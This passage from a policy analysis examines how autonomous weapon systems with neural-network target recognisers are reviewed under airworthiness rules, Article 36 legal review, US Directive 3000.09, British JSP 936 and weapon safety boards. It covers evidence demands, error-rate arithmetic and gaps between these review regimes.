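
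Copeland proposes an extra step, the functional review, which covers only those software functions that the targeting rules regulate. For the recogniser, the reviewer would identify distinction as the main rule and decide what standard the component must meet. The reviewer would then define where and how the force expects to use it, obtain performance data, and assess the legal risk in each setting. Testers would run realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations, and might find that the force can lawfully use the recogniser in only some of them. The reviewer would also determine how much human control the aircraft needs and confirm who is responsible for its use. Australia wrote this step into its review guide and in March 2024 planned to trial it over the following one to two years.

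Copeland develops the approach at length in his book *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Vestner and Rossi also conclude in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* that reviewers of AI systems used in targeting need to assess compliance with targeting law.

The best argument for the narrower review is that equipment alone does not determine whether conduct in an attack is lawful. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that nobody can adequately assess a system's reliability without considering who is using it and in what context, and that a machine's laboratory results cannot be compared directly with human performance. A reviewer working years before a war does not know how much a particular bridge will matter or who will be standing on it. A favourable review also creates a practical danger, because a commander may treat it as permission and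 look less carefully at the target.

The setting in which a drone is used can also count in its favour. The Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025) says that aircraft like Fury are meant to give human pilots extra seconds to decide whether to strike. A reviewer who assessed the drone separately from the pilot would miss that benefit.

Supporters of the functional approach can reasonably reply that the reviewer only has to find out where the function works, not predict any particular attack, and that the scenarios can include the operator. Commanders also need this information to make their own judgement. An officer planning an attack can see that a motorway is full of civilian traffic, but not that the recogniser mislabels 2 per cent of lorries. Defenders of the narrow review can answer that an officer who does not know how a weapon behaves should not launch it, and that trainers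 and operational testers can supply the missing facts. That is true, but it means both sides accept that someone has to do the testing before the attack. They now mainly disagree about whether a lawyer must see the results before the force accepts the weapon.

The functional approach is stronger for distinction than for proportionality. Testers can check whether a program has correctly labelled a vehicle as a military truck, because the question has a factual answer. Whether three civilian deaths would be excessive for destroying that truck depends on its value to the campaign and on a moral judgement that careful officers may make differently. Testers could check a program's estimate of how many people are nearby, but they have no agreed answers for scoring its assessment of whether the harm would be excessive. Software has become far more capable since Boulanin wrote in 2015 that no existing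 weapon could balance military advantage against civilian harm, but greater capability does not give testers those answers.

The standard for distinction is unsettled as well. A commenter on Lewis's post asks whether software that recommends targets must distinguish civilians from lawful targets as well as a human who does everything feasible, or must do better. Lewis lists 16 things for reviewers to consider. One is "normative inversion", which would occur if software assumed that everyone may be attacked, although the law generally presumes people to be civilians. A careless version of the recogniser could have the same fault with vehicles. If it had to label every vehicle "tank", "missile launcher" or "military truck", it would call a milk lorry a military truck. A reviewer can check for this quite easily by asking whether the component can answer "civilian" or "unknown", and what the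 aircraft does in response.

The human's role affects how much depends on the recogniser. Khachatryan says in one passage that Fury could attack if a supervising person does not intervene, and in another that a person must authorise each attack. These arrangements are legally quite different. If the supervisor is distracted for ten seconds, an aircraft subject only to a veto may fire based on the recogniser's label, whereas one that needs authorisation will not. Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026), describes the current software from Anduril and Shield AI as proposing actions without independently authorising lethal force. A reviewer should find out which arrangement the aircraft has and whether a software setting could change it.

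American practice may be closer to Copeland's approach than the three questions in the US manual suggest. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* says that US policy documents describe the reviewer's task as determining whether autonomous functions can stay within the law under realistic operational conditions. Doing that thoroughly includes testing distinction.

### Approval with conditions

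Buchan takes a middle position. He leaves the decision on each attack to the commander, but wants the reviewer to ask whether a new weapon makes compliance harder and, if so, to attach conditions. The ICRC guide recommends that the force write such conditions into its rules of engagement or operating procedures. Australian reviewers can find a weapon "generally lawful" subject to listed considerations. *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sanders and Copeland, 2020) likewise sees a role for reviews in restricting autonomous weapons where the weapons cannot comply predictably and reliably.

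Buchan illustrates this with an uncrewed ground vehicle that carries a machine gun and selects and engages targets by pre-programmed criteria. In tests it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable terrain and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed, on unstable terrain and in bad weather. He says the reviewer can give commanders a checklist so that they use the vehicle only where its use can comply with the principle of distinction.

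Buchan does not write out the checklist. One version might look like this:

| Subject | Condition | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The gun fires only below the highest speed at which the tests showed accurate results | An automatic lock |
| Ground | The vehicle engages targets only on the types of ground used in the tests | A tilt sensor and the choice of route |
| Weather | The gun stops selecting targets when rain, fog or dust reduces visibility below the tested level | A visibility sensor and the operator |
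| Civilians | The commander checks who is in the area before the mission, and again after a set time | Orders |
| Surrender and injury | An operator watches the video and can stop the gun at once | The operator |
| All other conditions | The gun stays locked unless an operator approves each target | An automatic lock |
| Software | The approval covers only the version that the testers used | Maintenance records |

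The entry on surrender is there because distinction also protects fighters who have given up or are too badly wounded to fight. A vehicle that separates combatants from civilians perfectly may still shoot a soldier with his hands up. The test results in Buchan's example don't measure whether it would.

The example also describes only two of the eight combinations of good or bad speed, ground and weather. The vehicle might be accurate at low speed in the rain, or rain alone might ruin its performance. Until somebody tests the other six combinations, the reviewer should treat them as outside the approval, as the entry for all other conditions does.

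Limits built into the machine are usually more dependable than written instructions, because a soldier under fire may ignore a manual but cannot easily bypass a lock on the gun. The international lawyer Marco Sassòli, quoted by Buchan, allows for both "specific instructions" and "construction changes that make certain uses impossible". However, an enemy can exploit a built-in limit. An enemy who learns that the gun stops in heavy rain will attack in heavy rain, so the commander has to know about the limit in advance and have another way to protect the unit.

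Some conditions restrict very little. *The utility of weapons reviews in addressing concerns raised by autonomous weapon systems* (Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders, 2023) suggests, in a passage that Buchan quotes, that a review of artillery or another weapon that affects a wide area may advise against using it near civilians unless the military advantage outweighs the risk. This condition mostly restates the rule of proportionality. It may remind a gunner of the law, but it gives the gunner no new information about the weapon.

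Buchan's conditions for Where's Daddy? have a similar weakness, because they mostly repeat duties commanders already have. He would have the reviewer warn commanders about the risk of excessive civilian harm and require a careful estimate of it before each attack. Commanders would also have to consider waiting until fewer civilians were present, or using a more precise or less destructive munition. The system exists to find people at home, so its normal use endangers their families. A stricter reviewer might therefore forbid its use against low-ranking fighters, whose deaths bring little military advantage.

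Khachatryan reports that American reviewers conditionally approved a loitering munition, finding it lawful in itself but restricting it to open battlefields until its sensors could better distinguish lawful targets from civilians and medical personnel. He doesn't name the munition or a source, so the case is more useful as an illustration than as evidence of what reviewers do.

Buchan says that if the necessary conditions are technically impossible or prove inadequate, the reviewer may conclude that the force cannot use the weapon lawfully and so cannot deploy it. The example aircraft should avoid that outcome because its recogniser performs well on the supply route. A reviewer could approve it for attacks on vehicles there, provided an operator confirms each target. Engineers could program the route's boundaries into the aircraft and block weapon release outside them. But if refugees start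 using the road, the share of correct labels will fall even inside those boundaries, and the approval will protect the refugees only if someone notices the change and stops the attacks.

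## What evidence can the legal reviewer demand?

Article 36 does not mention evidence, so each state chooses what to base its determination on. A reviewer therefore needs a national rule, a ministry order or a clause in the supplier's contract to get the recogniser's test results. An airworthiness engineer can point to an unmet criterion in the certification basis, but legal reviewers have no agreed list of criteria.

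Other states have little power to insist on better evidence. Parties to the Protocol can ask one another how they conduct reviews, but no party has to publish what it found.

### What the ICRC recommends

The ICRC's 2006 guide lists the facts a reviewer should examine, starting with a full technical description of the weapon, including its intended targets and how it destroys or injures. The reviewer should then establish how accurate and reliable the targeting mechanism is, how often it fails, how large an area the weapon affects, and whether its effects can be confined to the target. The reviewer should also learn what wounds the weapon causes, how many victims are likely to die, whether a reasonably equipped hospital could treat the survivors, and how long any environmental damage would last. For the example aircraft, nearly all the medical and environmental questions concern the missile.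 The recogniser falls mainly under one item, the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism.

The ICRC also recommends that reviewers have the power to request further information and order tests, both from government departments and from outside bodies. A 1979 US Army regulation cited in the guide lets the Judge Advocate General, the service's senior lawyer, require a weapon's developer to supply specific information and carry out experiments, such as studies of the wounds a bullet causes. A reviewer of the recogniser might similarly order a test on a thousand civilian lorries.

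The ICRC's 2006 guide does not include training data in its list of evidence. A post on the ICRC's law and policy blog said the guide was being updated in consultation with states, and The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* reported in 2019 that an update was under way. The ICRC's publication page still presents the 2006 version, so reviewers have to adapt it to neural networks themselves.

### What a learned component adds

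Some of that work has taken place at expert meetings that Australia convened and University of Queensland researchers wrote up. Before the first meeting, in Sydney in March 2023, the researchers drew 18 discussion points from governments' submissions on autonomous weapons. The participants refined these into a list of elements of good practice, according to the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices*. Experts from eight states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, attended the second meeting in 2024. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) lists industry's role, security and the need for several kinds of expertise among the meeting's themes. At the third meeting, in Geneva in March 2025, government experts presented their national practices (*Progressing the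 Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). None of this binds a state, but a reviewer can cite it to justify asking a programme office for training records.

In his SIPRI paper, Boulanin asks for three kinds of document: the manufacturer's account of how the system performs, the force's plan for using it, and reports of independent tests. Buchan adds that the reviewer must be able to understand how the developer trained the system. He also quotes the report of the 2023 Sydney meeting, where several participants wanted users and their legal advisers to know which operating conditions, command arrangements and threats a review had covered. Applied to the recogniser, these recommendations lead to a list like this:

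| Evidence | What the reviewer should be able to find out |
|---|---|
| Training records | Where the images came from, who labelled them, how many are synthetic, and whether they include civilian lorries from every region where the force expects to fly |
| Test results by condition | How many labels were right and wrong for each type of vehicle, in each kind of terrain, weather and light |
| Known failures | Every kind of mistake the developer has seen, including those it believes it has corrected |
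| Intended setting | Where the force plans to fly, how much civilian traffic to expect there, and what decoys an enemy might use |
| Limits on use | The heights, speeds and weather beyond which nobody has tested the recogniser, and what stops the force from exceeding them |

Boulanin wants tests to cover the operator and the surrounding equipment as well. They should establish whether a trained operator can understand and override the system, and whether anyone can foresee the consequences of a failure or a cyber-attack. Engineers should test the sensors and the software separately, then the whole system. If the weapon relies on satellites or ground radar, they may also have to test what happens when those fail. Suppose the example aircraft normally checks the recogniser's labels against a radar track. The reviewer could not tell from good results with the radar working how many lorries the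 aircraft would mistake for military trucks once an enemy had jammed the radar.

### What keeps the evidence from the reviewer

Secrecy affects the legal review even more directly than the airworthiness assessment, because the reviewer has to judge the weapon's expected use. That use is best described in war plans, which the supplier may not see. Boulanin also expects the code of autonomous weapons to remain highly classified, and he warns that governments may withhold test results from one another to avoid liability.

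Public scenarios could help a little. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, announced a catalogue of them, the *Field Manual* (2026), for April 2026. It describes realistic air, land and naval operations, with questions about compliance with humanitarian law for each. A supplier without security clearance could test its system against one of these scenarios, and a cleared reviewer could then compare the scenario with the real plan. The test results become less useful as the differences between the scenario and the plan increase.

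Goussac and Liivoja observe in their Lieber Institute paper that companies may hold extensive performance data that would be useful in a legal review, but that contracts and proprietary rights can prevent them from sharing it. A company has a fair reason to protect training images that took years to produce. It also has a less defensible commercial incentive to hide the recogniser's failures until the customer has paid.

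Even a reviewer who receives the data may not be able to interpret it. Buchan says reviewers need a "good grasp" of the weapon and have to work closely with technology experts, though they need not be experts themselves. He doubts that a commander and a legal adviser reviewing a complex AI system in the field would have the knowledge or be able to reach the experts. When the ICRC compared national procedures in 2006, the permanent members of three review bodies included a military doctor and officials from planning, logistics and military engineering. Such a group is better suited to reviewing a new bullet, since a doctor can judge the wounds it causes. Reviewing a neural network also takes someone who would notice, for example, that the test images came from the same flights as the training images. Boulanin recommends technical training for the lawyers and some legal training for the engineers.

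Lawyers tend to have less influence the later they join a project. The ICRC recommends reviews from the concept stage onwards, and in any case before the state signs a production contract, because abandoning an unlawful weapon after years of work is expensive. For learned components, lost records are also hard to replace. A developer can easily note why it discarded 5,000 blurred images on the day it does so, but may be unable to reconstruct the reason three years later. Goussac and Liivoja add that armed forces acquire some AI more like a service than like goods, through repeated changes, so the lawyer may find no obvious point to step in.

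### What a contract can secure

A state that buys a weapon has to review it for itself. According to the ICRC, it cannot simply rely on the manufacturer's opinion that the weapon is lawful, or on another state's evaluation, and it should obtain all relevant data from the seller before the purchase. One reason is that sellers "may well make impressive assertions concerning accuracy, effects, or even legality", as the British military lawyer Justin McClelland wrote in an article that Buchan quotes. Even an honest and correct opinion could mislead the buyer, because the manufacturer may have assumed that the aircraft would patrol an empty coast, while the buyer intends to use it over motorways. The United Kingdom reviews equipment even when another state has reviewed it and already uses it.

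The seller's data are a different matter, because the buyer can check them. For the recogniser, a purchasing contract could oblige the supplier to:

- hand over the training records and all test results, including the bad ones, for the exact version it delivers;
- disclose known failures, and report new ones after delivery;
- let government staff watch its tests;
- let the buyer test the recogniser on images that the supplier has never seen;
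- allow the buyer's lawyers and technical advisers to read all of this in confidence;
- impose the same duties on subcontractors, such as the company that labelled the images.

The fourth term is probably the most useful, and it requires little from the supplier. The buyer needs only a working copy of the recogniser to run the test, so the supplier can keep its training images and the network's weights to itself. The buyer can also choose images that reflect its war plans without showing them to anyone outside the government.

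A large customer can insist on such terms before it signs. A small state buying a finished product may have to take what the supplier offers, and Boulanin notes that such states may lack the money and expertise to run their own tests. He suggests that allies cooperate on testing. If the supplier still refuses, the reviewer can withhold approval or limit it to conditions for which there is evidence. The effect depends on the reviewer's authority. The ICRC finds it hard to justify acquiring a weapon without a favourable determination. Boulanin wrote in 2015 that Germany's review group could ask for information beyond what industry supplied, but that its conclusions were only recommendations.

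### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose that the supplier does hand over its results, and that they look excellent. The recogniser detects 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of civilian ones. As with the supply route and the motorway in Section 5, the share of alerts that are correct also depends on the traffic. If m is the share of vehicles that are military, d the detection rate and w the rate of wrong flags, it is:

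P(military | alert) = d × m / (d × m + w × (1 − m))

The table applies this to 1,000 vehicles on each of two roads.

| | 100 military vehicles | 10 military vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles flagged | 95 | 9.5 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 9 | 9.9 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 91% | 49% |
| Share of all vehicles labelled correctly | 98.60% | 98.96% |

On the second road, about half the alerts are for civilian vehicles. Yet the figure in the bottom row, which a seller would probably advertise as "accuracy", is slightly higher there, because most of the vehicles are civilian and the recogniser is right about nearly all of them. A program that never flagged anything would score 99 per cent on that road.

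The reviewer therefore needs an estimate of the traffic and a separate figure for each error rate, because missing a tank is mainly a military problem while flagging a lorry is a legal one. The reviewer also needs to know which civilian vehicles the recogniser gets wrong. If the 900 civilian vehicles on the first road include ten ambulances, and the recogniser flags nine of the ambulances and no other civilian vehicle, its rate of wrong flags is still 1 per cent. But it is unfit for use on that road, because the law gives medical vehicles special protection.

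A reviewer can use the same formula to work out how much testing to ask for. For 90 per cent of alerts on the second road to be correct, the recogniser could wrongly flag no more than about one civilian vehicle in 940. By the 3/n rule from Section 3, testers would have to show it about 2,800 different civilian vehicles with no wrong flags to support that rate with 95 per cent confidence. If only 60 of the civilian vehicles in the test were in desert, a perfect result on those 60 would still be consistent with a wrong-flag rate of 5 per cent in desert. At that rate, only about one alert in six would be correct on a desert road with the same traffic. The reviewer should therefore insist on separate results for each condition, with the number of vehicles behind every percentage.

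### How accurate is accurate enough?

No treaty sets an acceptable error rate. Boulanin considers a system that recognises a lawful target 30, 80 or 100 per cent of the time, and concludes that reviewers can decide what is sufficient only case by case, depending on the target, the weapon's effect and the surroundings. This is sensible, but it leaves the programme office without an error rate to design to. If an engineer asks for a number early in the project, the lawyer should give at least a provisional one.

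Human performance is the obvious candidate for a benchmark. *Holding autonomy to account*, from the University of Queensland, asks whether the law should require an autonomous weapon to match a human or to do better. Requiring it only to match a human has some logic, because the rule on precautions already accepts that careful people make mistakes. One argument for a higher standard is that a machine does not have to fire to save its own life, so it can wait for a clearer view. Another is that all copies of a network share the same weaknesses (see Section 3).

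Both standards compare error rates, which can be misleading when the machine works much faster than a person. A crew that checks 50 civilian lorries an hour and misjudges 2 per cent of them makes one mistake an hour. A recogniser that checks 5,000 an hour and misjudges 1 per cent makes 50. The recogniser has half the crew's error rate but puts 50 times as many civilian lorries on the list of possible targets.

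As noted in Section 5, a machine's laboratory results are also not directly comparable with a person's performance in the field. A fairer comparison would put crews with and without the recogniser through the same realistic missions and count the civilian vehicles each group chose to attack. Boulanin's checklist includes a similar question about how far automation improves distinction, proportionality and precautions compared with existing weapons. It would be hard to justify giving crews the recogniser if those using it did worse. Even if they did better, the reviewer would still have to ask whether the result was good enough, since the existing method might be poor.

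### Does the reviewer need an explanation?

Lawyers disagree about whether good test results can ever be sufficient when nobody can explain how a network reached them. Buchan suspects that unexplained success may be luck (see Section 1). He says technical experts must satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may have to confine the system to defensive tasks or stable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout. Goussac and Liivoja write that without an explanation of how a system gets from input to output, it can be difficult or even impossible to assess its reliability and foresee the consequences of using it.

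The case for relying on tests is that reviewers have always done so to some extent. Nobody can explain exactly how an experienced soldier tells a tank from a tractor at two kilometres, and armies test whether recruits can do it. Liivoja, Massingham and colleagues argue that the law requires the users of an autonomous weapon to be reasonably confident about how it will operate. Thousands of varied trials could provide that confidence for a narrow task, even if nobody can explain why the network succeeds.

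The comparison with the soldier is weak because people can usually guess what will confuse another person, such as fog or a good disguise, but a network may depend on something that no examiner would think of. If nearly all the military trucks in the training images were driving in columns and nearly all the civilian lorries were alone, the network could learn to recognise columns. It would score very well on test images from the same source, but might label a convoy of refugees as military.

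An explanation could reveal this before anyone was hurt. Engineers might cover up the neighbouring vehicles in an image and find that the label changed. A test could also reveal it, if somebody thought to photograph civilian lorries in a column. The two kinds of evidence are therefore less opposed than the dispute suggests, because a partial explanation is often most useful for choosing the next test. The reviewer can reasonably demand evidence about which features of an image the recogniser's labels depend on, followed by tests designed to exploit any dependence that looks dangerous. A complete account of what every weight does would be much harder to supply and might not help a lawyer.

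The reviewer should require more explanation the more widely the force wants to use the weapon. Test results may be enough for one well-tested supply route. If the force wants permission to fly anywhere, the reviewer also needs some reason to believe that the results will hold in untested places, because no test programme can cover every place.

Political pressure has focused more on prediction than on explanation. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called for a ban on weapons whose operator cannot predict the outcome of using force. Such a ban might permit a network that nobody can explain if its behaviour is well measured and its surroundings hardly change, yet rule out a simple, fully explained program in a crowded city.

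### Who runs the tests?

A legal reviewer almost never has a test range, so someone else produces the evidence, often the manufacturer. Boulanin describes outsourcing as a way to reduce costs, and reports that the United States sends a military adviser to the manufacturer to make sure testing meets the agreed standard. But the manufacturer still gains from a good result, and one adviser may not notice which scenarios the company left out.

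The United States also has its own requirements for government testing. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, reissued in January 2023, calls for realistic developmental and operational testing. Developmental tests check whether a system meets its specification, while in operational tests ordinary military users try it in combat-like conditions. The directive requires testers to consider adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures, which for the recogniser would include decoys. It also requires a legal review before formal development of certain autonomous weapons, which is preliminary, and another before fielding, so the second reviewer should have test results to read. In December 2024 the department added a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

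The armed services run most operational tests themselves. Since 1983 a separate Pentagon office, headed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has approved the test plans of the programmes it oversees and reported the results to the defence secretary and Congress. The office does not decide whether a weapon is lawful, but it is useful to a lawyer because its analysts understand testing and do not work for the people who want to buy the weapon.

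In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to end its contractor support and cut its staff from 94 to 46, leaving 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He wrote in a memorandum that some of the office's work was redundant or went beyond what the law required, and estimated the savings at more than $300 million a year. Removing real duplication would not harm the legal review, but AI-enabled weapons need more analysis per programme than older ones, for the reasons the desert and ambulance examples illustrate. The cut came less than six months after the department issued its manual on how to test AI-enabled weapons.

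The services' own testers can still produce good evidence, and a legal reviewer can still ask for it. But with fewer independent analysts to examine a test plan, the reviewer is more likely to be the first person outside the programme to ask how many civilian lorries were in the test. This was already a practical problem by late 2026, when the Air Force had ordered its collaborative combat aircraft into production. An exercise like Emerald Flag can provide the error rates a legal reviewer needs only if testers put civilian traffic on the roads below and count the wrong labels.

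## What does neither review examine?

The example aircraft's recogniser is based on a hypothetical Airbus case in which a neural network on a surveillance drone labels vehicles, infrastructure and weapon systems for a human operator. In their 2025 safety assessment, de Cacqueray and colleagues assigned the network development assurance level E because a wrong label has no effect on flight safety. DO-178C sets no objectives at that level, so the developer would not have to give the airworthiness authority any evidence that the labels are right.

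The grade is correct because the drone flies the same way even if the network misclassifies a milk lorry as a missile launcher. Any harm comes later, when somebody attacks the lorry. To count that harm, airworthiness engineers would have to judge targets and rules of engagement, which is neither their job nor what they are trained to do.

De Cacqueray and colleagues still recommend putting the network through the W-shaped process, because the mission depends on the system being available and effective. At level E this is only advice, and a customer who wants the process followed has to require it in the contract.

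A lawyer who expects engineering evidence from the certifiers may therefore find that they have none. The lawyer may also wrongly assume that the authority's approval of the drone with all its equipment covers the accuracy of the labels.

Even a developer who followed the recommendation could leave out the data the lawyer most needs. The published data requirements specify that, in most of the datasets, 84 per cent of the images contain at least one type of target and 16 per cent contain none. In a test set of 8,000 images, 1,280 would have no target, but all of those could show empty hillsides, because no requirement mentions civilian vehicles. None mentions the force's own vehicles either, so the network would learn to find tanks without learning to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. A real customer would add to these requirements, but they are a fair sample of what engineers specify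 when their aim is mission success.

### How the two reviews compare

| | Airworthiness | Weapons legal review |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can this configuration fly safely within its limits? | Would international law prohibit its use in some or all circumstances? |
| Legal force | National rules; department policy in the US | Treaty duty for parties to Additional Protocol I; policy in the US |
| Who decides | The airworthiness authority, after other officials accept the risks | Whichever official or committee the state chooses |
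| Standard of proof | Agreed criteria, each with a method of compliance | None in the treaty |
| Output | A certificate or temporary release, with limits | A finding of lawful, unlawful or lawful with conditions |
| Independence | The US Air Force keeps the process separate from the programme and the operators | Article 36 does not require any |
| Publicity | Criteria are public, but most military approvals are not | States tend to keep results secret |
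| After entry into service | Each aircraft must stay in its approved configuration and in a safe condition | Article 36 mentions no monitoring, though a changed weapon may need a new review |

The engineers have no reason to apply their method of proof to the recogniser, and the lawyer, who does have a reason to seek proof, has no agreed method for doing so. Neither the engineers nor the lawyer has to find out whether the aircraft is good at its mission, or consider attacks on the force's own troops, which the law of armed conflict hardly regulates.

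### The senior review under Directive 3000.09

In the United States, a panel of senior officials comes closest to examining what both reviews leave out. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the panel's approval for many weapon systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive aims to minimise "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not intend to attack. These can include strikes on a civilian lorry or a friendly tank, and they include failures caused by decoys and jamming.

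Officials make the first of two decisions before formal development, when the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design and the test plans. They must verify, for instance, that the weapon will keep each engagement within the time and area the commander intends and, if it can't, will end the engagement or prompt the operator for input. They also check that the design and planned use account for risks to non-targets.

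Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary, and the officials need test results from realistic conditions, not only plans. They must also verify that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and that somebody is watching for changes in its surroundings, input data and use. Fielding means operational use, so an exercise such as Emerald Flag does not trigger this second decision.

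Many systems never reach the panel. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms at all, so the Airbus surveillance drone is outside it even if its labels lead to an attack. Four kinds of armed system are within the directive but exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected;
- weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles, ships or aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they select only materiel as targets;
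- weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels on the same two conditions;
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to materiel.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons matters most for the example aircraft. Software in these weapons may find, identify and prioritise possible targets and time the shot, provided that the operator controls which targets to engage. The aircraft is therefore exempt as long as an operator has to select every target, even if the operator always accepts the recogniser's label. The directive's testing rules still apply, but the senior officials do not see the results.

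The exemption has limits. Picking out a particular formation of tanks counts as selecting a target group, but telling the aircraft to attack any tank of a certain model does not. An aircraft with an autonomous mode also needs approval, even if the force expects to use it mostly in semi-autonomous mode.

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a September hearing in Washington where critics raised this concern. If the recogniser flags 30 vehicles a minute, its operator has two seconds for each. A person can do little more than agree in that time, but the exemption still holds because the operator formally selects the targets.

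It is also unclear who decides whether a weapon is exempt. The directive calls for a written determination before development and another before fielding. A working group advises when a service asks, but a service that wants a weapon quickly has a reason not to ask. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for clarity about which person or agency decides that a review is necessary.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. As worded, the waiver does not cover the testing rules, which are in another section, or the legal review, which other directives also require. A weapon that skipped the senior review could still have a lawyer's opinion and test results, but no senior official outside the service would have had to read them together.

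Outsiders can't easily tell how often weapons go through the senior review. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), the Pentagon said in March 2019 that no weapon had needed one, and by 2023 it would not comment on any particular system. The public therefore does not know whether the collaborative combat aircraft passed the review, received a waiver or were exempt.

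### The 2026 argument over the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The memorandum also requires a yearly review of the directive, according to *Defining Autonomy* by the Washington think tank CSIS. There is no clear public sign that the Pentagon has issued a new edition, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the process. The Pentagon must tell Congress about changes to the directive within 30 days (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but that duty does not extend to the public.

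The memorandum is meant to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", a phrase that Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) quoted in a letter of concern. He asked how the new directive would prevent attacks on American troops by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and systems that recommend targets. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the present review, and the present directive does not cover systems that recommend targets, such as an advisory recogniser.

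CSIS would close that gap by treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing terms. The CSIS proposal fits the Airbus case better, because the danger there comes from how people use the labels, not from the drone itself. But if the review covered every program that informs an attack, the panel could not keep up. Limiting it to software that nominates particular targets would keep the number of reviews manageable.

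The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027, one of several proposals before Congress, would write the existing review into law and add testing criteria, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Those reports could be very useful to legal reviewers, who now depend on developers to disclose known mistakes. But the draft gives much of the checking to the operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed cutting by two-thirds.

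According to Responsible Statecraft, a bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would require senior officials to approve "high-consequence" uses of AI, including lethal targeting, and to notify Congress. This could cover the recogniser even with an operator in charge, depending on how the department read "lethal targeting". A bipartisan House bill would put requirements for human oversight into federal law, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). In late October the Center for American Progress, a think tank, was still urging Congress to include safeguards in the defence bill.

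The Pentagon is pressing its reviewers to move faster. A memorandum of 5 November told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Delay is a risk when drones are flying over a base, but if officials record only the risks of refusal, the records will make a reviewer who stops a bad weapon look obstructive.

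### Britain's rules for dependable AI

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. The policy applies to AI whether or not it is part of a weapon or affects flight safety, so it covers both a recogniser at level E and office software that recommends targets. Project teams must assess ethical risks, refer the more serious ones to more senior people, and plan how humans will control the system and how to keep it reliable throughout its life. Each defence organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee this.

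JSP 936 supplements the airworthiness and legal reviews. Because it must apply to administrative software as well as missile seekers, it does not set an acceptable rate of wrong labels. The organisation that wants the system also does much of the assessment. Still, a British legal reviewer can expect someone to have gathered evidence about the recogniser, which level E does not guarantee.

### Weapon safety boards

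Weapon safety boards try to prevent munitions from unintentionally firing, exploding or leaving the aircraft. In July 1967 a rocket fired by accident on the deck of the American aircraft carrier *Forrestal*, and the fire that followed killed 134 people. The US Navy then set up a board to review the safety of its weapons and explosives. The US Air Force has a similar board for non-nuclear munitions, and Britain has a review panel for ordnance, munitions and explosives.

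The boards look for independent barriers. MIL-STD-1316, the American design standard for fuzes, requires at least two independent safety features, each released by a different physical condition. Launch acceleration might release one and airflow in flight the other, so a missile that falls off a trolley does not arm. In the example aircraft, a board would trace every path from the two networks to the missile's release circuit and look for a barrier that software cannot remove alone, such as an operator's switch. It could do this without knowing how either network works.

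That barrier does not help if the operator closes the switch because the recogniser has labelled a friendly truck as an enemy one. The missile then works as designed. MIL-STD-882E, the system safety standard from Section 2, covers unintentional death, so it could treat the result as an accident. If engineers apply it this way, software that only informs the operator has a criticality index of 3, which calls for analysis of its requirements and architecture and in-depth safety testing. The same recogniser could then be at level E in the airworthiness file and index 3 in the weapon's safety file. That depends on somebody listing "attack on own forces" as a hazard early in the programme.

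### Which mistakes would somebody catch?

The table applies these bodies to the example aircraft. No single aircraft would normally face all five, because the senior review is American and JSP 936 is British. "If autonomous" means the senior review would examine the problem only if the aircraft can attack without an operator selecting the target.

| Mistake | Airworthiness authority | Legal reviewer | Senior review | JSP 936 | Weapon safety board |
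|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manoeuvring component dives into the ground | Yes | No | If autonomous | Partly | No |
| The missile leaves the aircraft by accident | Partly | No | If autonomous | Partly | Yes |
| The recogniser labels a civilian lorry as military | No | Yes, with the right test data | If autonomous | Probably | No |
| The recogniser labels a friendly truck as an enemy one | No | No | If autonomous | Probably | Perhaps |
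| The operator accepts labels without checking them | No | Perhaps | If autonomous | Probably | No |
| The recogniser misses an enemy missile launcher | No | No | If autonomous | Probably | No |
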